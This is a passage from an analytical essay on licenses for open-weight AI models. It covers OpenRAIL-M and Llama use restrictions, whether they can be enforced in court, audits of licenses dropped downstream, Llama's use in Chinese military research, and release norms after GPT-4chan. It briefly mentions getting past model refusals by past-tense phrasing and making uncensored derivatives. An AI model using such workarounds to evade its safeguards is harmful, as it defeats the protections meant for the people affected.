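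A later version written for Stable Diffusion and similar image generators, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, dropped two of the 13 restrictions, according to the RAIL Initiative. These were the labeling rule and the ban on impersonation, which mentions deepfakes by name. The license still bans illegal use and harassment, so it covers most sexual deepfakes, but dropping the impersonation rule is odd because image generators are the kind of model people are most likely to use to break it. Kilcher, who had released GPT-4chan under a permissive license, proposed another version, OpenRAIL++-M. It removes a duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model and leaves the list of restrictions blank for the licensor to fill in.

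### Llama and Gemma

Meta's license for Llama 4, which took effect in April 2025, lets users copy, modify and share the models for free, subject to conditions. *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, the download page for one of the models, includes the full text. Users accept the license by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. Anyone who shares the model must include the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the name of any derivative with "Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse.

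The license incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids many uses, including malware, weapons development, disinformation, military applications, and practicing medicine or law without authorization. Unlike OpenRAIL-M, it also forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Making an uncensored derivative of Llama 4 therefore seems to breach the license regardless of how the derivative is used. Users must also not "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes, but anyone who publishes a derivative cannot be sure of preventing such use.

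The same policy does not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the European Union. Meta describes the whole Llama 4 family as multimodal. People and companies in the EU may use products that other companies build with Llama 4, but they have no license to the weights.

Termination is much simpler than in OpenRAIL-M. Meta may end the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. California courts handle disputes.

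Google's Gemma models have followed a similar approach, with the restrictions in a separate document. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' documentation refers readers to a Gemma Prohibited Use Policy. Alibaba gives users of its Qwen models less notice. It has published a usage policy, but the models' own pages don't mention it, and most of the models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

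Chae and colleagues argue that a developer cannot simply add a use policy to Apache 2.0. That license grants rights unconditionally, does not require users to accept anything, and lists all the conditions on redistribution, none of which concerns how people use the work. A user accused of violating a separate policy could point to the license as permission. To restrict use, a developer needs to put the restriction in the license itself, and the license then stops being open source.

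### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source. The definition's sixth criterion bars a license from restricting use in any field, such as business or genetic research. A license that bans use for medical advice fails this criterion, and so does one that bans a use nearly everyone condemns, because the criterion makes no exception for well-intentioned bans.

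The practical reason for the rule is that programmers routinely combine work by hundreds of authors. If each author attached a list of forbidden uses, anyone building on the result would have to satisfy every list, including terms that serve an author's politics more than public safety. For example, Hugging Face cited a ban on political activity when it removed a model of Xi Jinping singing, and that ban came from the license of a single component.

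The RAIL Initiative states in capital letters that its licenses are not open source, but it calls them "open" because anyone can reuse, adapt and sell the models outside the restricted uses. The group has campaigned for such restrictions since 2019, and Contractor and colleagues made the academic case for them in a 2022 paper, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. Part of the argument is that models differ in kind from source code. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* therefore distinguishes licenses for data, applications, models and source code, and explains that BLOOM's restrictions covered the model but left its code under ordinary open source terms.

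OECD's *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, an entry in its catalog of tools for trustworthy AI, argues that a developer who releases a model without use restrictions has no legal tool if somebody misuses it. Use restrictions may also deter some people before anyone tries to enforce them, and the duty to pass them on is meant to extend that effect to users of derivatives.

Supporters and critics of use-restriction licenses both have a point, but the licenses burden some users more than others. The RAIL Initiative warns that developers who switch from an open source license to OpenRAIL may lose users, who could no longer redistribute derivatives under open source terms. The users most likely to leave for that reason are companies whose lawyers read licenses, while someone planning to harass people with the model has little reason to care what its license permits.

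### From A to B to C

Suppose developer A releases a model under OpenRAIL-M, including its ban on impersonation. B ticks a box accepting the license and downloads the model. B fine-tunes it and publishes the derivative under the permissive MIT license, leaving out the list of forbidden uses. C downloads B's version, never sees A's terms, and uses the model to impersonate a colleague.

A use-restriction license does not bind the developer who grants it, who remains free to put the model to the uses it prohibits, within the law. A person who accepts the license and then passes the model on without the restrictions has broken it. Someone who gets the model from that person and puts it to a prohibited use has broken a rule without knowing it existed. The developer's options against either of them depend first on whether the developer owns the weights in any legal sense.

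If copyright protects a model's weights, it binds everyone, including someone who got the model from a licensee and never saw the license terms. That person would need permission to copy the model, and the licensee had no right to give it without the restrictions. The duty to pass on restrictions is modeled on "copyleft" software licenses, which rely on copyright in the same way.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, and although a developer chooses the data and the training method, an algorithm sets the billions of weights. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts an AI system to a client giving instructions to an artist, and concluded that the person is usually not the author of the output.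 Henderson and Lemley think a developer's control over individual weights is no greater than a prompter's control over the output. They also point out that American copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Downloading a model also copies the whole file exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. This seems right for most of the file, but a court might give more credit than they do to the many choices made in training a model.

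A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, but this is also difficult because most developers collect what is available online, filter it automatically and own little of it. A developer that claimed its weights were a stored copy of the training data would be making the same argument as the authors and artists who are suing AI companies. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but this hardly helps, since users can run the same weights with other programs.

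The question is still open. Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent in 2026, though they also consider protection unlikely.

### If only a contract is left

Without copyright, A has to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. B is the easy case because American courts generally accept a click as agreement. They often accept use of a website too, if it displays a clear link to the terms, but are more skeptical when a user had no reasonable notice, and C had none. OpenRAIL-M defines "You" as anyone who uses the model, and Meta's license treats use as acceptance, but neither provision is likely to bind someone who received the weights without the license text.

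B may have a defense too. In the United States, contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley describe a split among the courts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that an ordinary contract between two parties differs enough from copyright to avoid preemption. Many courts have followed it, but others have become less willing to. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a song lyrics website that had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was using a contract to control copying, which is governed by copyright law.

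A 2024 ruling in California went further. The social network X had sued Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts, for violating X's terms of use. Judge William Alsup found that X was trying to create a "private copyright system" covering material it did not own. He distinguished X's terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. The terms of an open-weight model, which a developer offers to millions of strangers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, look more like X's.

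Restrictions on harmful use have a better chance of surviving in court than most other terms. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects people's identities, so a court could see it as having little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley think such terms might survive where a ban on building competing models would fail. They are less hopeful about terms that regulate copies and derivatives, such as Llama's naming rule. By the same reasoning, the duty to pass on the list would be vulnerable, because it applies when someone distributes copies.

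If weights do have copyright, the strengths are roughly reversed. A copyright owner can sue for infringement only over terms that limit the permission to copy, modify or distribute, and must enforce the license's other promises under contract law. The pass-on duty fits well among the terms that limit permission, since clause 4 of OpenRAIL-M permits distribution only if the distributor meets its conditions. The ban on medical advice fits less well. BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, seems to have tried to fix this in its own OpenRAIL license, which makes compliance with the listed restrictions "a condition to the grants". That wording helps, but a court may still question whether giving medical advice is sufficiently related to copying.

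The table shows A's possible claims against each person under American law.

| Person | If the weights have copyright | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| B, who clicked to accept | Infringement and breach of contract | Breach of contract, unless a court finds it preempted |
| C, if B had included the license | Infringement, and perhaps breach of contract | Breach of contract, if notice followed by use counts as agreement |
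| C, as in the example | Infringement | Probably none |

Ordinary laws against fraud and harassment still apply to C, as they would if the model had no license. A use restriction adds to the law only where the law permits the use or is too weak to stop it, and in the example it adds nothing against C.

Use restrictions can also fail to bind a later developer even if no one drops the license terms. Suppose one developer keeps the license but runs the model as a public chatbot, and another trains a new model on the chatbot's answers. OpenRAIL-M counts the new model as a derivative. But developers generally claim no ownership of a model's outputs, and someone who collects those outputs after they are posted online has not agreed to the license.

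Developers have considered one other legal route against people who remove safeguards. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. A developer might argue that a model's refusals are such a lock, since they can keep it from reproducing copyrighted text memorized in training. The argument was plausible enough that researchers asked for an exemption, with some support from the US Justice Department. Henderson and Lemley doubt that it would succeed. The law requires a measure that actually controls access, and users can get past refusals by phrasing a request in the past tense, or remove them by accident while fine-tuning for another purpose.

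### Finding a violator and proving a loss

Even if a court would enforce the license against a user, the developer must first learn of the breach, and the developer of an open-weight model does not see what people do with it on their own machines. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations of the Llama policy. Such reports can reveal a published derivative, because its page is public, but private misuse usually comes to light only if the output can be traced to a particular model. Developers can therefore detect a derivative published without the required license terms more easily than a forbidden use.

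It is also unclear who may sue. Under Meta's license the other party is Meta, so Meta would normally have to bring the claim. OpenRAIL-M is harder to interpret because its restrictions can pass through several parties. Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the company's version to harass him online. The company could probably sue the harasser if the harasser had agreed to its terms. Mitchell can't tell whether BigScience could also sue the harasser, whether it could sue the company for failing to act, or whether he could sue as the victim.

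To enforce the license, a victim would have to show that it was meant to benefit people like them. Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, made a similar argument when it sued the television maker Vizio. It claimed that buying Vizio's televisions gave it the right to enforce an open source license on software it had not written. Mitchell thinks a stronger license could state that people harmed by misuse may enforce it, and could require redistributors to report suspected violations to the original developer. Neither change would bind a person who never agreed to the license, but both would increase B's legal risk.

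Damages are another obstacle. Contract law compensates the wronged party for its own losses, and A loses little when C impersonates a stranger. A well-known company might claim that the misuse hurt its reputation, but it would struggle to quantify the harm. American copyright law allows fixed awards without proof of loss, but generally only if the owner registered the work before the infringement, and the Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without human authorship. A might do better to seek a court order to stop the misuse. Meta's license also requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues Meta over the users' actions. This could be expensive for a company but would have little effect on a person with no assets.

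All this assumes that A can name the defendant. An uploader may be known only by a username, and an order from a California court has little effect on someone in a country that won't enforce it. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can deter people surprisingly well, but only if someone can find them and hold them to account. Even if A finds the defendant, A can recover only as much in damages as the defendant can pay.

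Developers have rarely gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had by late 2024, although many people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images that its license forbids. One likely reason is that many developers train on material collected from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly could strengthen the case against itself, and if it lost, the precedent would weaken everyone's licenses. Cost is a less convincing explanation, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world.

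Public authorities can act against harmful uses of a model without relying on its license. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, so it did not matter what license terms the owners had accepted. Henderson and Lemley would generally prefer to rely on public law, with legislatures deciding which uses of AI are unacceptable and forbidding them directly.

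A statute can also support a license. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden labels into the content their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add these labels. If it learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system, by law as well as by contract. The revocation requirement would be awkward to combine with OpenRAIL-M, whose grant is irrevocable.

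### What the threat can do without a court

Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult, but they think a license can be useful even if no court enforces it. An agreement screen makes misuse slightly harder and shows honest users the limits. Other developers can report violations, a releaser with a bad reputation can lose support, and a host can remove the model. These mechanisms are the best reply to Henderson and Lemley's skepticism, because none of them requires a judge to decide who owns the weights.

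Removal by the host is probably the strongest of these measures. If a developer finds a derivative of their model on the same platform without the required restrictions, the RAIL Initiative advises writing to the uploader first, in case the omission was an honest mistake, and then asking the host to remove the derivative. Third parties can also report the problem. In the A-B-C example, removal would let A prevent later downloads, including by people like C against whom A has no claim, but it would not recover C's copy.

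The reply accounts less well for what happens when someone resists. Takedown notices under American copyright law depend on the sender having a copyright. Meta used them to pursue copies of the first LLaMA and, according to Henderson and Lemley, gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. The Heretic project, by contrast, took down its uncensored Llama derivatives after a legal notice on Meta's behalf. The outcomes may have depended less on the strength of Meta's legal position than on whether the recipient was identifiable and thought the model was worth fighting for.

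### The choice the license leaves to its author

Even a perfectly enforceable license would not restrain a developer's decision to release a model, because it binds only other people. The developer also chooses the license, and one who considers the model harmless, or doesn't care, can choose a license with no restrictions on use. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, among those who hold a model, the one with the most favorable opinion of releasing it decides whether to release it and on what terms.

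In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running AI agents on a user's own computer, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). That license contains none of the prohibitions in Meta's Llama policy. Saini's *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) summarizes a report that Meta was trying to win developers back from Chinese competitors such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. If that is right, competition pushed a company with years of experience writing use restrictions to drop them, and no other developer had legal means to object.

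Restrictive terms may also make a release easier to defend. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta's response cited the Llama 2 policy's ban on certain high-risk uses. Mitchell suspects that some developers want an ethical license mainly to feel better about publishing, or so that others won't blame them. A license can serve that purpose whether or not anyone obeys it. The NTIA later mentioned the possibility of having the government approve a model's license before its weights are released. That would restrain the original developer, but the restraint would come from the government's power to withhold approval.

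Restrictions on re-release can, in principle, do more. Meta's rule against removing safety measures directly covers uncensored derivatives, and the Heretic case suggests that a known project may comply. But anyone who wants to publish such a derivative can start from a model without that rule. Muse Glimmer, gpt-oss and most Qwen models are licensed under Apache 2.0, which permits anyone to remove the refusals and share the result. As long as a good model is available on those terms, a strict license on another model mainly affects which model people choose to modify.

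## Whether downstream developers keep the restrictions

Use restrictions spread only if developers choose them for their own models and keep them when they build on someone else's. In 2025 about an eighth of the licensed models on Hugging Face had such restrictions. Most applications built on restricted models did not include the terms, probably more because developers were careless than because they meant to defy them.

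### How many models carry restrictions

OpenRAIL licenses spread quickly at first, rising from 0.5% of licensed repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 7% in January 2023, according to Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023). That made them the second most common category, though permissive licenses still covered more than 80%. A year later, *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (2024) counted about 41,700 models under Responsible AI Licenses, or 24% of all licensed models.

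McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Of these licensed models, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had an open source license. About 79,000 models therefore had use restrictions, nearly twice the number in January 2024, which fits the paper's description of adoption as increasing. But their share of licensed models had halved, because developers were publishing models under other licenses even faster.

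Longpre and colleagues found that models with an acceptable-use policy in their license accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Chae and colleagues found a use policy for 106 (21.2%) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, while 61.4% had permissive licenses.

These figures are hard to compare because some include unlicensed models and others don't. The table leaves unlicensed models out throughout.

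| Source | What it counts | Date | Share with use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | Repositories (OpenRAIL only) | January 2023 | 7% |
| *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* | Models | January 2024 | 24% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Models | 2025 | 12% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads | 2023 | 21% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads | January–August 2025 | 14% |
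| Chae and colleagues | Models in the top 500 | January 2026 | 25% |

The number of restricted models has therefore grown, but their share of both models and downloads has fallen. The top-500 figure is higher, partly because it weights all 500 models equally. The sources also define use restrictions slightly differently, so a gap of a few percentage points means little.

RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) found no license on almost 70% of the roughly 2.9 million models it scanned in May 2026. It also warns that some labels are wrong. Some developers used Llama to train models and labeled them Apache 2.0, which they had no right to do, and the scan counts these as Apache models. Labels alone therefore don't show whether a developer dropped restrictions or never had any to pass on.

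### What gets lost on the way to an application

License drift is the loss of license terms as people build on a model, and some of it happens between one model and the next. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and traced how licenses changed between each model and those built from it. They classed 34.8% of the patterns as incompatible. In 19.3% of the incompatible cases, a license with AI-specific restrictions was replaced by an ordinary one, as when B relicensed A's model under MIT in the earlier example.

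Many more restrictions are lost when programmers put a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. They analyzed the code to check that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment, then compared the model's license with the licenses in the program's repository. By their reckoning, 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository (35.5%) broke the model's terms. In 85% of these cases, a model with a machine learning license, the category that includes OpenRAIL and Llama's license, ended up in a repository with a permissive license. Only 0.4% of repositories using such models kept a license of that type.

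The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licenses. Jewitt and colleagues also applied a European Commission compatibility table that has no rules for AI licenses, and it flagged only 3.2% of the same links. Their own table assumes that an application must include the model's terms even if its code has a different license. That is fair when the application comes with the weights. But the researchers found these programs by searching for the model's name on Hugging Face, and many probably fetch the model from there each time someone installs them. A programmer who publishes such a program shares only code, so the duty to pass on the terms may not apply.

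*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by the same group, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared license. Where all three had one, machine learning licenses survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and 78% of the steps ended in a permissive license. The second sample covered only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, so the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't mean that programmers had become more careful.

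StarCoder is a code-writing model with an OpenRAIL license. Of 321 applications that used it and had a known license, 314 dropped the machine learning label. Anyone who downloads StarCoder's weights from Hugging Face still has to accept the license, so Jewitt and colleagues overstate the loss when they write that no record of the prohibitions survives for these applications. People who use the application through a website would still never see the license.

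The third audit is a helpful comparison because it covers licenses without use restrictions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked at models labeled with MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, which require little more than a copy of the license and a copyright notice. Of 4,077 such models, 95.8% lacked the full license text. Programmers did much better with their own work, including both the text and a notice in 74.2% of the applications. But when a model came with proper notices, only 5.75% of the applications using it preserved them.

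Nobody gains anything by leaving out an MIT notice, so nearly all of these omissions must be careless. Most programmers who drop OpenRAIL or Llama terms are probably careless too. In the July 2026 audit, copyleft licenses survived 39% of the steps from model to application, about nine times the rate for machine learning licenses. Programmers have known copyleft licenses for decades, and ordinary compliance software can check them. The 2025 audit found that changing only the application's license could fix 86% of the license conflicts between models and applications.

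None of the three audits measured misuse. A recipe app built on Llama can lack the required license text without harming anyone, and people can use a model for harassment even when every license file is in place. The omissions still weaken the license, because a contract is unlikely to bind someone who never saw its terms.

Well-known companies also neglect such duties. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the coding company Cursor launched a feature in March 2026 that ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. Days later the Japanese company Rakuten released a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original license file. This is harder to explain as an oversight than failing to copy the file. Both companies failed to give credit, but neither had put the model to a forbidden use.

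### Llama in Chinese military research

The best-known apparent breach of a use restriction involves researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 1 November 2024) reported that six researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. ChatBIT gathers intelligence and answers questions on military subjects, and its makers hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military uses and espionage.

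*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes another case besides ChatBIT, a paper in which researchers at the state aerospace company AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In their simulation, this improved the score for jamming strategies by about 25–31%. Researchers at an institute under the arms maker NORINCO also explored using Llama 2 in combat simulations.

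How much any of this helped the Chinese military is unclear. ChatBIT's makers fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". The makers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, but did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

Which license terms applied to ChatBIT is also uncertain. Pomfret and Pang call its base model Llama 2 but date it to early 2023, as does Cheung, and Meta had released only the original LLaMA by then. If the base model was the original LLaMA, the researchers could have used the leaked weights without accepting Meta's license.

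Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It added that one "outdated" version of Llama mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. Meta had an obvious interest in saying this, but was probably right that the Chinese military didn't depend on Llama. By 2026 a Chinese military laboratory could choose among strong Chinese models whose licenses don't forbid military work.

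Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers". The researchers' conduct supports this, since they published their work under their own names in Chinese journals and evidently did not fear legal action from Meta. The ban did not stop them, whether they knew of it and ignored it or never read it.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen*, Clegg (2024) named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Scale AI was already fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Because so many partners were involved, Meta had probably begun preparing the change before the Reuters report.

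The Deccan Herald described Meta's decision as an exception to the acceptable-use policy, and the ban on military use stayed in place for everyone else. Later in 2024 Meta extended the exception to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It then added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).

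In practice, the policy forbids military use by anyone Meta has not approved. American contractors got Meta's permission, which suggests that the ban mattered to them, but the Chinese researchers did not ask for permission.

### The enforcement record

No developer of an open-weight model appears to have publicly sued anyone or ended anyone's license over a forbidden use. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described use restrictions as untested in court. Public authorities have brought the known cases. Besides San Francisco's suit against websites that digitally undress people, Henderson and Lemley cite criminal complaints over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

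Meta's legal notice to the Heretic project comes closest to an exception, but it didn't reach anyone who had used the project's models to do harm. The notice became public only because someone wrote about it on Reddit. Developers may have sent other warnings that the recipients quietly obeyed, so the public record could understate how often developers act. A lawsuit by a large company would probably be on the record, because reporters and lawyers would have noticed it.

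Developers' limited view of how their models are used helps explain the lack of cases. According to McDuff and colleagues, existing software can scan code and detect that a program uses a restricted model, but can't easily identify what the program is for. They want better tools, such as fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks that identify its output, along with a public forum for reporting violations. These would help most when a misuser posts the output online.

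Developers can also train a model to refuse some of the uses they forbid. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the risks Meta tried to reduce in training Llama 2, such as help with terrorism or unqualified medical advice, correspond to its acceptable-use policy. Refusals don't require anyone to detect a violation or go to court. They are probably the most effective way to enforce restrictions on an open-weight model, until someone makes an uncensored derivative.

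### Permissive licenses and competition

Most of the leading open-weight developers now use permissive licenses for at least some important models. Alibaba has done so with Qwen, OpenAI with gpt-oss, and Meta with Muse Glimmer. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V2 and V3 models but released R1 under the MIT license in January 2025. Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite models also have open source licenses.

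Moonshot AI and Mistral release some models under a "Modified MIT License", which RedMonk does not accept as an open source license because of the modifications. Google's Gemma models still had a separate use policy in the January 2026 data. In that sample of 500 popular models, Qwen accounted for 19.2%, almost as much as all the models with a use policy combined.

Developers have moved both toward and away from use restrictions. According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion went from a use-restriction license to an open source one and back again. PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, also favors restrictions. It prefers very open models whose licenses rule out unethical uses.

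Download figures are consistent with restricted models losing users to permissive ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI together drew between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025, while DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% in the year to August 2025. Hugging Face reports that most of the trending models created in 2025 came from China or were based on Chinese models.

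But the license is a poor explanation for most of this. The American companies' early lead came largely from models such as BERT and CLIP, which are used to classify text and images and predate acceptable-use policies. The timing doesn't fit well either. The share of downloads going to models with a use policy fell between 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and stayed at 9.7% in 2025 as R1 became the most downloaded new model. DeepSeek and Qwen also offered strong models in many sizes, which would have attracted users under almost any license.

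Restricted models can be very popular. At least four of the ten most-downloaded models that appeared on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025 had use restrictions: two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a compressed version of Llama 3.2, and DeepSeek V3. Most people who download a model seem to care more about what it can do than about prohibitions that nobody is likely to enforce.

Companies with legal departments are the most likely exception. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the open source software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that custom AI licenses are unfamiliar, restrictive and unclearly drafted, which creates a legal risk that real open source licenses do not carry. Fontana has a stake in this argument because Red Hat's business depends on open source, but a cautious company may well prefer a license its lawyers already know. Developers who want these companies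 as customers therefore have a reason to drop the restrictions.

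## Community norms and the case against conformity

A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, which others uphold with approval and blame. It affects only people who want the approval of others or need something from them. By contrast, a host can delete a model whatever its maker thinks, and a court can award damages against someone who sees nothing wrong with what they did.

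### What a releaser has to lose

Blame matters most to people whose colleagues control their employment, publications or funding. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* describes how scientists working with the gene-editing tool CRISPR adopted a rule against experimenting on human embryos. Journals agreed not to publish papers by anyone who broke it, and scientific bodies promised to exclude violators from conferences. Despite this unusually strong backing for the norm, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited babies. He lost his job, but the heaviest penalty, a prison sentence, came from the state.

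People who publish model weights usually depend less on their colleagues than biologists do. Yannic Kilcher, the maker of GPT-4chan, first meant to write a paper on whether the model's bots could pass for human, according to The Gradient. He dropped the idea, so no journal or conference could penalize him by rejecting the paper. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* describes him as the chief technology officer of the company DeepJudge, so he did not need a university's approval either. AI researchers mostly criticized the project, but users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine learning forum generally liked it.

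Blame deters anonymous uploaders even less. A username can also carry a reputation, but often among people who admire the removal of a model's refusals, and then the wish for approval encourages release.

### The letter against GPT-4chan

On 21 June 2022 two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, circulated an open letter titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". They accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it. But they condemned Kilcher for using GPT-4chan to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan without revealing that a bot had written them, and wrote that his actions "deserve censure".

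The letter did not object to the publication of the weights, which it mentioned only to quote Kilcher's description of the release as a prank. It made no request of Hugging Face, which had blocked the downloads two weeks earlier. Someone who kept or shared a copy of the model had not clearly broken the norm that Liang and Reich were defending.

AI Business reported that 360 people had signed by 5 July, including academics and staff of Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories included the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Meta AI managing director Joelle Pineau, and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere. Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou also signed, although they had helped compile and publish the 4chan dataset that Kilcher used. They evidently saw a difference between sharing hateful text for research and releasing bots that imitate it.

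Analytics India Magazine wrote that condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Earlier in June, one of Kilcher's defenders on Twitter had hoped that "safety people" would not bully independent researchers into silence. This criticism has some force, because Liang and Reich themselves wrote in the letter that the field lacked norms for deploying such models, and it is harsh to make an example of one person before anyone has agreed on a rule. But Kilcher had also broken a much older expectation, that researchers get consent before experimenting on people.

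No developer appears to have said that it withheld a model because of the letter, though a developer who quietly drops a project leaves no record. Kilcher had expressed mild regret to The Verge before the letter came out, in response to earlier criticism. The letter may have contributed to the long gap before anyone made a serious successor to GPT-4chan, but a lack of interest may have too.

Private advice might have achieved more than public blame. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company would probably have tried to discourage the experiment if Kilcher had asked. Kilcher did contact the company beforehand, but apparently about how to release the model, and nobody seems to have discussed the bots with him.

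### Proposals for a shared release norm

A month before the letter, Liang and Reich had helped propose a way to create the missing norms. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) observed that developers had very different release policies. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favored broadly open release. OpenAI offered the public access only through a programming interface, and Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models but had not released the models. Liang and colleagues saw a problem in each developer setting its policy alone, partly because a single release of an unsafe model could do significant harm.

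They suggested widening access in stages, from trusted colleagues to approved applicants and then to the public. Before each step, the developer would allow time for analysis and check that the model met a safety standard. To handle the applicants, they proposed a review board drawn from universities, companies and civil society:

1. The developer announces which models are available and what research it would most like to see.
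2. A researcher submits a short proposal that explains what access they need and how they will manage the risks.
3. At least three board members review it, one of them from the developer.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, the researcher gets access.

The community would learn when a developer overruled the board that Liang and colleagues proposed, so the developer would have to justify itself or accept some blame. They expected norms to emerge gradually from many such decisions, much as case law does. This resembles the collective deliberation that Bostrom and colleagues recommend as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and it could correct an honest mistake by a developer who took part. But the board, which nobody seems to have set up, would have covered only access for researchers, and a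 developer eager to publish could have chosen not to consult it.

Liang later joined Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues in warning that keeping AI closed could concentrate power more than at any time in the history of capitalism. They also acknowledged that open models might be easier to misuse. Someone can object to one reckless deployment and still generally prefer openness, which makes it harder to derive a simple rule about releasing weights from either view.

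More recent proposals rely on testing. Özcan and colleagues object to treating openness as a goal in itself, and want developers to open their models in tiers, depending on how safe each model has proved and where people will use it. A week after the July 2026 letter on openness, the AI company Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which proposes robust safety tests, staged releases and help for defenders. The company is also studying whether developers can separate a model's dangerous capabilities from its general intelligence. If that works, developers could publish the useful part without the dangerous capabilities, which would make the choice between openness and caution much easier.

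Under these proposals, the developer still judges its own test results unless a government requires otherwise. Two developers with the same results can disagree about whether the results are good enough, and the less demanding one will release its model. A shared norm would need developers to agree on a threshold as well as agree to test.

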